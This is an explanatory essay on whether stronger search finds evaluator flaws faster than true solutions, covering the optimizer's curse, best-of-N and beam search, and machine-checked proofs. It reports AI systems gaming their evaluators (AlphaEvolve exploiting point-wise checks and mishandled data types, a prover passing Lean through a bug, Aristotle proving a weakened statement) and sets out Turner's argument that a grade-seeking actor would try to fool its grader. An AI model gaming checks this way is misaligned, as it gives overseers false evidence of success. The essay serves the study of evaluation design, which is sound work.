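# Does stronger search find evaluator flaws faster than it finds true solutions?

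## What is searched, what does the judging, and what counts as a flaw

In computer science, search means generating candidate answers to a problem and keeping the ones that score best on some test. Chess programs search over moves, planning software over sequences of actions, and language models over answers to a question. A computer has to be able to run the test quickly and often, and the test is almost always an imperfect stand-in for what people want. A longer search may therefore find a better answer, or an answer that the test scores highly by mistake. Which of these happens faster matters in practice because developers now improve language models' answers by using more computation when the model is run (inference-time compute).

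Suppose a cyclist leaves home at half past eight and has to be at her new job by nine. She plans her route the evening before with a map program. She proposes a route, the program estimates the riding time, and she keeps the route if the estimate beats her best so far. Then she tries another. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same cycle of proposing, scoring and keeping, under the name "generate–evaluate–select", in software agents that rewrite their own code.

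The map program is her evaluator. A true solution is a route that really gets her to work in thirty minutes. Suppose the map still shows a footbridge that the council took down last spring. That error is an evaluator flaw, and a route over the missing bridge with an excellent estimated time is a false pass. She can end up with such a route without knowing anything about the bridge. More generally, Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that an optimisation procedure that simply keeps high scorers will drift towards the evaluator's mistakes without needing to understand them.

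Some errors are harmless. If the program underestimates every ride by two minutes, the route with the best estimate is still the best route. More generally, Wahi notes that adding a constant to the true score doesn't change the ranking, so picking the top scorer from a larger pool does no systematic harm. (The error does matter to a cyclist who accepts any route under thirty minutes, because a 31-minute ride now passes.) For robots, *A Survey of Robotic Navigation and Manipulation with Physics Simulators* (2025) likewise says that, beyond accurate scores, methods that rank high in simulation should also rank high on real hardware. Search can exploit an error when it favours some bad candidates over good ones.

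### Four evaluators

Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, sorts evaluators by whether the score comes from program code, a language model acting as judge, a human, or a simulator. Akhbari treats true quality as impossible to compute in practice and calls the difference between it and the evaluator's score the proxy-quality gap. The causes of this gap vary by field.

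In chess the cause is the number of possible games. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves and that there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games. A machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. So Shannon proposed stopping the search partway and scoring the position with a rough formula. A queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king counts 200, so that checkmate outweighs everything else. A side loses half a point for each weak pawn (doubled, backward or isolated) and gains a tenth for each available move. The score is one side's total minus the opponent's. Shannon thought that particular positions could probably contradict any such principle. For example, if White has just captured a queen and Black is about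 to recapture, the formula puts White a queen ahead.

Robot builders often use a physics simulator to evaluate a control policy, the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. The policy drives a simulated robot, and the simulator measures how well it does. Simulators are imperfect, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues explain in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025). Most assume that a robot's limbs are rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They simplify the contact between surfaces and rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces the motors' torque. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a particular policy does in each. The distinction matters for search because even a large reality gap may not harm a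 policy that never encounters the parts the simulator gets wrong, while a policy that relies on those parts can score very well in simulation and fail on a real robot. The success check can also be wrong. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulated part that counts as inserted because it reaches the right depth in its slot, but would not hold in a real fixture.

Automated planners work from a domain model. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) uses the classical STRIPS format, in which a state of the world is a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which add some facts and delete others. A plan passes if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A single missing precondition can let invalid plans pass. In Blocksworld, a toy problem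 about moving blocks, a hand holding one block should not pick up a second, but a model without that rule will accept plans in which it does. Sheng and Bercher note that flawed models also reject plans that would work. These wrong rejections create no false passes, but they hide true solutions from the planner, which makes it more likely to find a flaw first.

For software, the usual evaluator is a set of unit tests, short programs that run code on chosen inputs and check the results against the right ones. Edsger Dijkstra's classic objection, in his manuscript *EWD268*, is that a program has so many possible inputs that testing can reveal bugs but never show that none remain. *SWE-ABS* (2026) finds two kinds of gap in the tests of SWE-Bench, a well-known collection of programming tasks. Some relevant code never runs during the tests, and some runs but the tests accept behaviour that is only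 superficially right. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that tests can also fail correct programs, so, like planning models, they can err in both directions.

### Turning the search up

Methods of searching harder differ most in whether earlier scores influence later proposals. A blind search uses the evaluator only to choose among proposals it has already generated, while a guided search bases new proposals on those that have scored well.

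Drawing more samples is the simplest blind method. The cyclist has her program produce a hundred routes at random and takes the one with the best estimate. For language models, this is called best-of-N. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) describes a version in which the model also judges the answers. The model writes many answers in parallel, then checks each one repeatedly by rewriting it as a theorem with supporting proofs and looking for errors. The answer with the highest score is selected. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies resampling, a closely related method in which the model produces answers until one passes the verifier.

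Depth means looking further ahead before scoring. The cyclist might judge a turning by where it leaves her after five junctions instead of one. Shannon's basic chess method follows every sequence of moves to a fixed length, scores the positions it reaches, and works back, assuming each side picks the move that is best for it. It doesn't use scores to decide which positions to visit, so it is also blind. A program that drops weak-looking lines early to look deeper along the others is guided.

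Beam search is guided by scores from the start. It holds several unfinished candidates, extends each in several ways, scores the results and cuts back to the original number. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes this procedure for language models. A wider beam keeps more unfinished candidates. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), a testbed for AI agents that improve language-model training programs, the beam holds up to four programs and tries two changes to each, for eight experiments per round. *LATTS* (2025) describes a variant that adds depth by running each partial answer a few steps further before scoring it.

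More optimisation steps mean more rounds of small improvements. The cyclist, for example, keeps her best route and swaps one street at a time. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain this with a puzzle about joining 50 points by as many lines as possible without making a triangle or a four-sided loop. The search starts from a random drawing, adds or removes a line, keeps the change if the score goes up, and stops when no such change raises it. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system they tested, does this to computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better-scoring programs, an evaluator scores the new ones, and the best of those become the starting point for the next round.

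Longer reasoning is the hardest kind of search to classify as guided or unguided. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and it can extend the search by writing more. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude way to force this, in which the software suppresses the stop signal when the model is about to stop and appends the word "Wait". No outside evaluator has to score the working as the model writes it, so in that sense the search is unguided, apart from any checking the model does on its own text. But developers train these models by rewarding answers that a grader scores highly, so a grader has already shaped what the model tends to propose. And if the model can run tests while it works, it is doing guided search against those tests.

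These efforts have no common unit. The cyclist needs the same number of estimates for a hundred random routes as for a hundred small edits to one route, but the two searches cover quite different parts of the map.

### Three things to measure

"Finds flaws faster" can mean at least three things, and one search can give a different answer on each:

- (a) Which does the search find first, a false pass or a true solution?
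- (b) What share of the accepted candidates are false passes, as effort grows?
- (c) Does the true quality of the chosen candidate fall as effort grows?

An example with invented numbers shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the cyclist draws routes at random. One in ten is good and passes the thirty-minute limit on the map, one in fifty passes only because it uses the missing bridge, and the rest fail. On (a), she finds true solutions faster, since the first route to pass is a good one five times in six. On (b), more search makes no difference. Each draw is independent of the others, so about a sixth of the passing routes are false whether she draws twenty or twenty thousand.

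The answer to (c) depends on how she chooses. If she takes the first route that passes, more draws never make her worse off, and her chance of getting a good route climbs towards five in six. Suppose instead that she takes the route with the shortest estimate, and that the bridge shortens estimates so much that every route over it beats every route that avoids it. Her chance of getting a good route is then 10% with one draw, 54% with ten and 13% with a hundred. Beyond some point in that range, more draws lower her chance. So with one map and one way of proposing routes, true solutions come first and the false share holds steady, but the final choice can still get much worse.

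Guided search can also change (b). If she starts each new route from the last one that scored well, a single route over the bridge leads to many more like it. The same happens with good routes, and which kind comes to dominate depends on how high each scores and how easy it is to reach by small changes.

### Anecdotes and dose-response results

Much of what people repeat about search and evaluator flaws consists of anecdotes in which a search returned something absurd. Georgiev and colleagues report one such "cheating phenomenon". When a mathematical condition had to hold everywhere but the evaluator checked it only at separate points, AlphaEvolve sometimes found constructions that exploited the difference. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) mentions candidate programs, also from AlphaEvolve, that raised their score by returning an unexpected data type, which the scoring code mishandled.

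Such stories show that a flaw existed and that search could reach it, but not how many true solutions the same search found or whether a weaker search would have found the flaw just as soon. Georgiev and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to improve on the best known constructions for several of their 67 problems, so describing only the cheating would give a one-sided picture of the system.

A dose-response result can settle more. The term comes from medicine, where researchers give different groups different amounts of a drug and compare what happens. Here the dose is search intensity. The experimenter keeps the evaluator and the source of proposals fixed, increases the search effort in steps, and measures the true quality of the result at each step. The cyclist would let her program try one route, then ten, then a hundred, and ride the top-scoring route each time. Comparing a strong language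 model with a weak one is a different experiment because the source of proposals changes too.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a good model of the design. It gives coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents can see one set of tests, which tries features one at a time. A second set, which they never see, combines those features. For example, the visible tests for a database check three commands separately, while a hidden test might use all three in a single query. The study records the gap between the two pass rates at each step of the search, under three search strategies. The visible tests are the evaluator, the hidden tests stand in for true quality, and the number of steps measures the amount of search.

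The hidden tests are a better evaluator than the visible ones, but still an imperfect one. Wahi regards true reward as an idealisation and asks researchers to spell out what their independent check measures. A growing gap alone doesn't answer (c). If the visible pass rate climbs from 60% to 90% while the hidden one climbs from 55% to 70%, the gap grows from 5 to 20 points even though the program has improved. Only a fall in the hidden score would show that the extra search did harm.

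There are three main views on how these measurements should come out. The first is that stronger search finds the flaws first, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that noise has inflated (overestimation bias). The second is that it finds the solutions first. The third is that extra search helps up to a point and then hurts. The next three sections explain these views, and the sections after that test them on games, robots, planners and language models.

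## The view that stronger search finds the flaws first

Suppose that ten of the cyclist's routes each take thirty minutes. Her map program's estimates are right on average, with a typical error (standard deviation) of two minutes. The shortest of the ten estimates will be about 27 minutes, so if she picks that route, she will get to work about three minutes later than she expected. With a hundred such routes, the shortest estimate will be about 25 minutes, and she will arrive about five minutes later than she expected.

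*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. The paper is about decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the recommended option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an overestimated option is more likely to rank first. Hobbs and Hepenstal had already proved something similar for optimisation models. If a model's coefficients are estimates, the best value it reports is too optimistic on average.

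If picking the highest-scoring candidate from a list favours evaluator errors, picking from a longer list should favour them more. This is the reasoning behind the view that stronger search finds the flaws first.

The basic result needs very few assumptions, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Call the candidate with the highest score the winner, and the candidate with the highest true value the champion. The winner's score is at least as high as the champion's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (score minus true value) is at least as large as the champion's. Which candidate is the champion doesn't depend on the scores, so the champion's error averages zero. The winner's average error is therefore zero or more.

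### How large the inflation gets

Now suppose that n candidates all have the same true value, and that each score adds an independent error from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The chance that a single error exceeds some level t is at most e<sup>−t²/2σ²</sup>. With n candidates, the expected number of errors above t is at most n times that. This bound falls to one when

t = σ√(2 ln n)

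where ln is the natural logarithm. Errors far above this level are rare, so the largest of the n errors should be somewhere near it.

For 1,000 candidates, the formula gives 3.72σ, slightly above the exact average of 3.24σ. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive the same formula for language models that use beam search, and a more precise version that gives about 3.26σ. The simpler formula is inaccurate for small pools. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, point out that it gives 1.67σ for four candidates, when the correct figure is 1.03σ.

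The inflation grows slowly as the search gets larger. It is 1.54σ with ten candidates and only about twice that with a thousand. Halving the evaluator's noise would cancel that increase.

The overstatement can still be large in practice. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score on the small set overstated real accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

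Real differences between the candidates reduce the inflation. Smith and Winkler analyzed three options whose estimates have a standard deviation of one. If the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 0.85. If their true values are one unit apart, it is 0.54, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54. In their 2007 correction, Smith and Winkler attributed the mistake to a simulation error, and the corrected disappointment is larger almost everywhere.) Errors that every estimate shares, like the map program's two missing minutes per ride, don't add to the inflation.

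### An example in which half the winning score is error

So far the candidates have mostly been equally good, so a search has had no better one to find. A fairer example also lets true value vary. Each candidate's true value comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, its error comes independently from the same distribution, and its score is the sum of the two.

The score then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best of ten scores averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18. True value and error have the same distribution and contribute to the score in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it, and the winner's expected true value is 1.09. This even split holds for any score, and therefore for any number of candidates.

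| Candidates | Expected winning score | Winner's true value | Winner's error | True value of the best candidate in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The even split comes from giving true quality and error the same spread. In general, the real share of the winning score is the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the score. If errors have three times the standard deviation of true quality, only a tenth of the winning score is real. Hu and Tang use a version of this ratio. On their 16-question tests, the best rewrite's real advantage over the average rewrite in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage.

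People who hold the flaws-first view worry most about the fourth column. A candidate chosen at random has no error on average, but the winner among a thousand has an error of more than two standard deviations in its favour.

### Why real errors may be worse than noise

Random noise is a fairly mild kind of error because a second test can expose it. If the cyclist gets a fresh, independent estimate for her chosen route, the new number will be right on average. This doesn't work when the evaluator is systematically wrong. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities to raise their employment. They built the simulation so that no assignment policy could beat a random one. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to judge the policy, still reported gains of around 60%. The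 paper also shows that training a second model on separate data doesn't reliably solve the problem, since the second model can make the same mistakes as the first.

Search also tends to leave the region where the evaluator is reliable. A learned evaluator is usually most accurate on candidates that resemble its training examples, but a search for unusually high scores will often end up among unusual candidates. In Atari games, *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) found larger value errors for moves that the trained player would not normally make, and looking ahead often lowered the player's score. Robotics researchers call the inflated results of optimising in an imperfect simulator "simulation optimization bias".

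If some candidates have noisier scores than others, the noisy ones have an advantage. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay about a term coined by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten possible actions whose estimated values are all unbiased. Five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. With one action of each kind, the bad one gets the higher estimate about 38% of the time. With five of each, a bad one gets the highest estimate about 90% of the time.

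Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount each estimate according to how noisy it is, using a prior judgement of what such options are usually worth. That would help here if the analyst knows which estimates are noisy. *Goodhart's Curse* argues that the prior and the noise estimates can also contain errors, and that a wide enough search will find those errors.

A counting argument also supports this view. A true solution has to meet every requirement of the task, while a false pass only has to meet the ones that the evaluator checks. Suppose a programming task has ten requirements, and a random candidate has an independent one-in-two chance of meeting each. One candidate in 1,024 meets all ten. If the tests cover only seven requirements, one in 128 passes, and seven in eight passing programs are wrong, so a search that stops at the first pass will probably return a wrong program. Stroebl,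 Kapoor and Narayanan study the ceiling that such false passes put on the accuracy of resampling.

*Goodhart's Curse* gives a more extreme case, in which an AI system maximises smiles as a stand-in for happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles than usual, but covering everything in microscopic smiley faces would produce vastly more without making anyone happy. According to the essay, the problem should get worse as AI systems become more capable, because a wider search can reach smaller loopholes.

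### Turner's argument against grading plans

In the arguments above, search is a mechanical process that drifts towards errors. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner made a stronger argument about agents whose goal is a high evaluation. He criticised a design in which one part of an AI system (the actor) proposes plans and another (the grader) evaluates them. For example, developers hoping to get an AI that makes diamonds might build a grader that predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce and an actor whose goal is the highest possible grade.

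Turner objects that this actor cares about grades rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader into returning an enormous number is exactly what it wants. He compares a child who values working hard with one who wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard, and who chooses plans by consulting his mental model of her. The two behave alike at first. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and judges plans that involve being near him slightly more favorably, so the second child starts spending time by the gym. As the second child gets much smarter, he finds stranger errors, which the first child has no reason to look for. For example, scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head at a particular angle might make his model of her return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

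Turner thought a better grader wouldn't solve the problem, because the actor is trying to defeat whatever grader it has. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would fail to train a grader secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they would fail even if the grader were somewhat smarter. Turner proposed giving the AI the goal itself instead, so that it wants diamonds rather than high estimates of diamonds.

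The argument is narrower than it may look. Turner explicitly excluded the use of grades as a training signal, since rewarding a system for good behaviour doesn't necessarily make it want the reward. The objection also doesn't apply to someone who thinks of five plans for the afternoon and picks the most appealing. Most of the searches in the previous section fall somewhere between these cases and what Turner objected to. Best-of-N returns whatever gets the highest score, but it does not aim to fool the evaluator.

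Other alignment researchers disputed the conclusion, arguing that a grader with errors can still be good enough if the actor can't find or exploit them. They added that developers who try to give an AI the goal itself may get it slightly wrong, for example by rewarding it for pictures of diamonds that they took for real ones. The AI would then pursue the wrong goal just as hard. These objections seem right to me, but they don't refute Turner's central point that an agent seeking high grades has a reason to look for the grader's errors, and that more search helps it find them.

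### Disappointment is not harm

The main reply to the flaws-first view is that a larger search also finds a much better candidate, even though the error in its score is larger. In the table, as the search grows from ten candidates to a thousand, the winner's true value and the error in its score both rise from 1.09 to 2.29. Anyone who believes the final score of 4.58 will therefore expect twice the value they get.

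The statistician Andrew Gelman makes this distinction in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), writing that the curse is that a naive estimate of the result is too optimistic, not that the optimiser makes bad decisions. In the worked example, halving every score makes the forecasts right on average but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search returns the same candidate. *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that when score and true value are correlated and jointly normal, picking the highest score is still the best strategy.

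Noise does create a gap in value between the candidate chosen and the best one available, which economists call regret. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, notes that minimising regret requires only picking the right option, not accurately estimating its value. In the table, regret rises from 0.45 with ten candidates to 0.95 with a thousand. At every size, the noisy search captures about 71% of the value a perfect evaluator would have found, so its results keep improving even as regret rises.

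The counting argument has a similar weakness, because search can find flaws first and still greatly improve the chance of getting a true solution. Seven out of eight passing programs are wrong, so on measure (a), which kind the search finds first, the answer is usually a flaw. But submitting a single random program gives a true solution one time in 1,024, while drawing until a program passes gives one about one time in eight.

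More search does harm only if the errors follow a less favorable pattern, and unequal noise can be enough. In the example with ten actions, the average true payoff is a loss of about $1.50 with one action of each kind and about $17 with five. More options make the choice worse because the bad actions have noisier estimates.

An evaluator can also be accurate almost everywhere but wrong about the options it rates highest. Bastani and colleagues construct a case with a single setting that runs from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises steadily until the setting is close to 1, then drops to zero. A straight line, used as the evaluator, fits this very well except at the end. If the true outcome peaks at 100 when the setting is 0.99, the line's typical error is less than 6, so a developer who checked it on random settings would have little reason to distrust it. But the line predicts the best outcome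 at a setting of 1, where the true outcome is zero. If a search tries random settings and keeps the one with the highest prediction, its expected true outcome is 50 with one try, 87 with ten, 63 with a hundred and 10 with a thousand.

The outcome of stronger search also depends on how many candidates are correct. Dalal and colleagues analyse a worst case in which only one candidate is correct, however large the pool. Each wrong candidate added is another chance for a scoring error to put a wrong one on top, while the correct one still gets a single score, so its chance of winning falls. If a fixed share of candidates is correct, higher scores can be more trustworthy. Suppose a tenth are correct, with true values one standard deviation of noise above the rest, and the noise is normally distributed with the same spread for every candidate. Then about 16% of the candidates that score above the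 average wrong one are correct, compared with 65% of those that score at least three standard deviations above it and 83% of those that score at least four above it.

Hu and Tang describe another way search can cause harm, using a program that repeatedly edits itself. Suppose every proposed edit is slightly and equally harmful, and the program tests each round's edits on fresh questions. It keeps the top-scoring edit if that edit appears to beat the current version. The more edits it tries per round, the more likely it is that one will appear better by chance. Each accepted edit then lowers real performance, while the log records only gains. The assumption about harmful edits is plausible, since after the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the Qwen models' rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Hu and Tang saw performance decline in some exploratory runs, but the decline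 didn't recur in their larger, preregistered study.

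## The view that stronger search finds the solutions first

A search can return a true solution only if it has generated one, however accurate the evaluator is. On a hard problem, a small search usually hasn't. People who expect more search to help begin their argument with how quickly the chance of generating a true solution rises with the number of attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

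1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01), 300 attempts include at least one success 95% of the time. As a rule of thumb, 3/p attempts are enough for a 95% chance of success, unless p is zero, in which case every attempt fails.

*Large Language Monkeys* made this argument for language models in 2024. It found that coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves, kept rising up to 10,000 samples per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample each and 7.1% with 10,000. On a subset of the SWE-Bench tasks, an open model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the programming problems even with 10,000 samples.

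Coverage of a set of problems rises more slowly than the single-problem formula suggests, because p varies between problems. If half the problems have p = 10% and the other half have p = 0.1%, thirty attempts per problem will solve nearly all of the first half, but solving as much of the second half will take about 3,000.

The 2024 scores are now out of date. One of the tests came from miniF2F, a collection of school competition problems written so that a computer can check the proofs. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems led by Google DeepMind, AI systems now routinely solve more than 99% of miniF2F. Newer studies use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) allowed $300 per attempt on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only the newest model solved any, with a success rate of about 3% and a cost of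 roughly $10,000 per solution. A few problems probably had good odds and most had almost none. A hundred attempts at each would therefore probably solve fewer than the 95% expected if every problem had a 3% chance.

*h1* (2026) reports repeated attempts at six Erdős problems, with 16 runs per problem for one model. On problem 125, all 16 runs of the h1 system ended in software timeouts, and more runs of the same kind would probably have timed out too.

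The subtitle of *h1*, "A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving", refers to *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that built in human knowledge. He named search and learning as the two general methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows. His examples of search were chess and Go, where the rules determine who won. The essay gives good reason to rely on search when success is that clear, but it doesn't address evaluators that are wrong.

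Coverage doesn't deal with that either. If each attempt has probability p of being a true solution that passes and probability q of being a false pass, true solutions make up p/(p + q) of the passes (five in six for the cyclist), however long the search runs. So anyone who holds the solutions-first view also needs a reason to expect q to be small compared with p.

### Replacing guesses with outcomes

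One reason is that a longer search can replace estimates with real results. If the cyclist judges a turn by looking five junctions ahead, she still has to guess how long the rest of the ride will take. She doesn't have to guess if she follows each route all the way to work.

Reinforcement learning has a simple formula for this. Suppose a program looks k steps ahead, collects the rewards r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>k</sub> along the way, and uses an estimate V for everything after that. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, a number below one. The score of a line of play is

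r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + … + γ<sup>k−1</sup>r<sub>k</sub> + γ<sup>k</sup>V

If V is never wrong by more than ε, the score of the best line after each first step is wrong by at most γ<sup>k</sup>ε, so the first step the program chooses is at most 2γ<sup>k</sup>ε worse than the best one. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 1.8ε for one step of lookahead, 0.7ε for ten, and less than 0.1ε for thirty.

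The number of lines searched doesn't appear in the limit. A deeper search has more errors to choose from, as the flaws-first view predicts, but each error has less effect.

The argument holds only if the steps and rewards along the way are exact, as they are in a board game but not in a robot simulator. It also requires discounting, or real rewards before the end that make up for its absence. Chess has neither, so the search's values come entirely from the scoring formula until the search reaches checkmate or a draw. Deeper search before that point could cancel or magnify the formula's errors.

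Theorem proving, where a search can reach a definite solution, offers some evidence. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, searches a tree of possible proof steps and succeeds only when it finds a complete proof that passes a computer check. *Formal Conjectures* ran it on 100 statements, about half of them research results with known proofs and the rest mostly simpler. AlphaProof proved 43.1% of them with 1,000 search simulations and 48.7% with 16,000. Each figure is an average of ten runs that varied by about one percentage point, so the gain is real, but it is small for sixteen times as much search.

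Letting the models use the checker while they worked made a much larger difference. Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of the statements in one go and 68% when it could run the checker and revise its proofs. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 26.5% to 62%. With tools, the models also did more computation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the feedback.

### Spending more on the check

Most questions don't come with an automatic check, and *Large Language Monkeys* found that without one, extra samples soon stopped helping. On a set of harder maths questions, the coverage of a small Llama model rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. But when a majority vote or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) picked the final answer, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. A correct answer was nearly always among the samples, but the selection methods often failed to pick it.

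*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* used much more computation to select answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and judged each answer up to 50 times. An answer's score was the fraction of times the model judged it correct. If the top three answers scored within 5% of one another and disagreed, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

| Test (number of questions) | Correct with one answer | Correct with the most common of 200 | Correct with the highest-scoring of 200 |
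|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a US school competition (15) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Part of the reason is averaging. If the errors in 50 judgements are independent, their average has about a seventh of the noise of a single judgement. The winner among 200 equally good answers, by the formula in the previous section, has a score inflated by about 3.3σ with one judgement per answer, but by less than 0.5σ with 50. Averaging doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

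A larger pool of answers is more likely to contain a correct one, but it also contains more wrong ones that could fool the judge. To separate these effects, the study measured accuracy only on questions for which at least one answer in the pool was correct. The extra wrong answers should have lowered accuracy on these questions. The more surprising result was that accuracy rose as the pool grew, even with the number of judgements per answer fixed.

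The study calls this "implicit scaling" and attributes it to differences among correct answers. Some reach the right result but skip a step or make an error that doesn't affect the result, and a careful judge may reject them. A larger pool is more likely to include a correct answer with clean reasoning, which is easier to recognise. In terms of the flaws-first argument, the best true solution improves faster than the most convincing wrong one as the pool grows.

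One AIME question is an extreme example. Of the 200 answers, 124 gave the result as 1, so a majority vote would have chosen it. Only one answer gave the correct result, 601. It scored 98%, while the answers of 1 averaged 36% and the highest-scoring wrong result, 6, scored 76%.

These results come from one generation of models, and the scores in the table come from single runs. The AIME sample is tiny. At full strength, the method cost about $650 per question, although filtering out weak answers early reduced this to $200. On one group of 44 olympiad questions, it got 10 correct, while a majority vote got 11. The study attributes this to the format of the questions. Accuracy was still rising at 200 answers, the largest pool tested, but it could fall in much larger pools.

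### Proofs that a computer can check

Machine-checked mathematics comes closer to a perfect evaluator than anything else in this field. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs, a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Apart from bugs in the software, a wrong proof of a given statement can't pass. That makes q almost zero, so a search can try as many proofs as its owner can pay for.

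AI systems now do this on a large scale. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about one in eleven led to a published result. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code.

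OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, points out that none of the three had Lean code. This is only weak evidence that computer checking works, because all three withdrawals came from one error, and a single error placed at random would have landed among the manuscripts without Lean code more than half the time.

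### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker checks a proof only against the formal statement it receives, which may not match the intended theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> is not equal to c<sup>n</sup>. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean also defines division by zero as zero, and 2 − 3 as zero in the natural numbers, which can mislead someone translating a theorem.

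The mistake in the Fermat example does little harm, because nobody can prove the false version. Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem about the shortest period of a repeating sequence. The Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period, but did not exclude zero. Every sequence trivially repeats after zero steps, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them.

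The best-known case involving an AI prover is Erdős problem 124, which the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave to Harmonic's system Aristotle. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that Aristotle exploited a weaker version of the problem than Erdős intended, and that nobody noticed the mistake until Aristotle found a trivial proof. *Formal Conjectures*, which supplied the Lean statement, reports that the statement contained an unintended extra assumption but that Aristotle's proof didn't use it. Both accounts could be true if the extra assumption was harmless and the problem was easier than the one Erdős intended even without it.

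Provers have also passed the checking software without a valid proof. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a kernel-checked proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three cases of this among the proofs credited to DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five well-known collections and confirmed 398 defects by machine. The count doesn't show how common wrong statements are, because many of the problems are copies of one another, and about half of the defects come from a single collection that declared statements as axioms, which a prover could cite. *Formal Conjectures* offers a better estimate. An audit of the 100 statements used to test AlphaProof found 14 that didn't match the intended mathematics. Seven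 were about as hard as the intended problem or harder, four were impossible to prove, and only three were weaker than intended.

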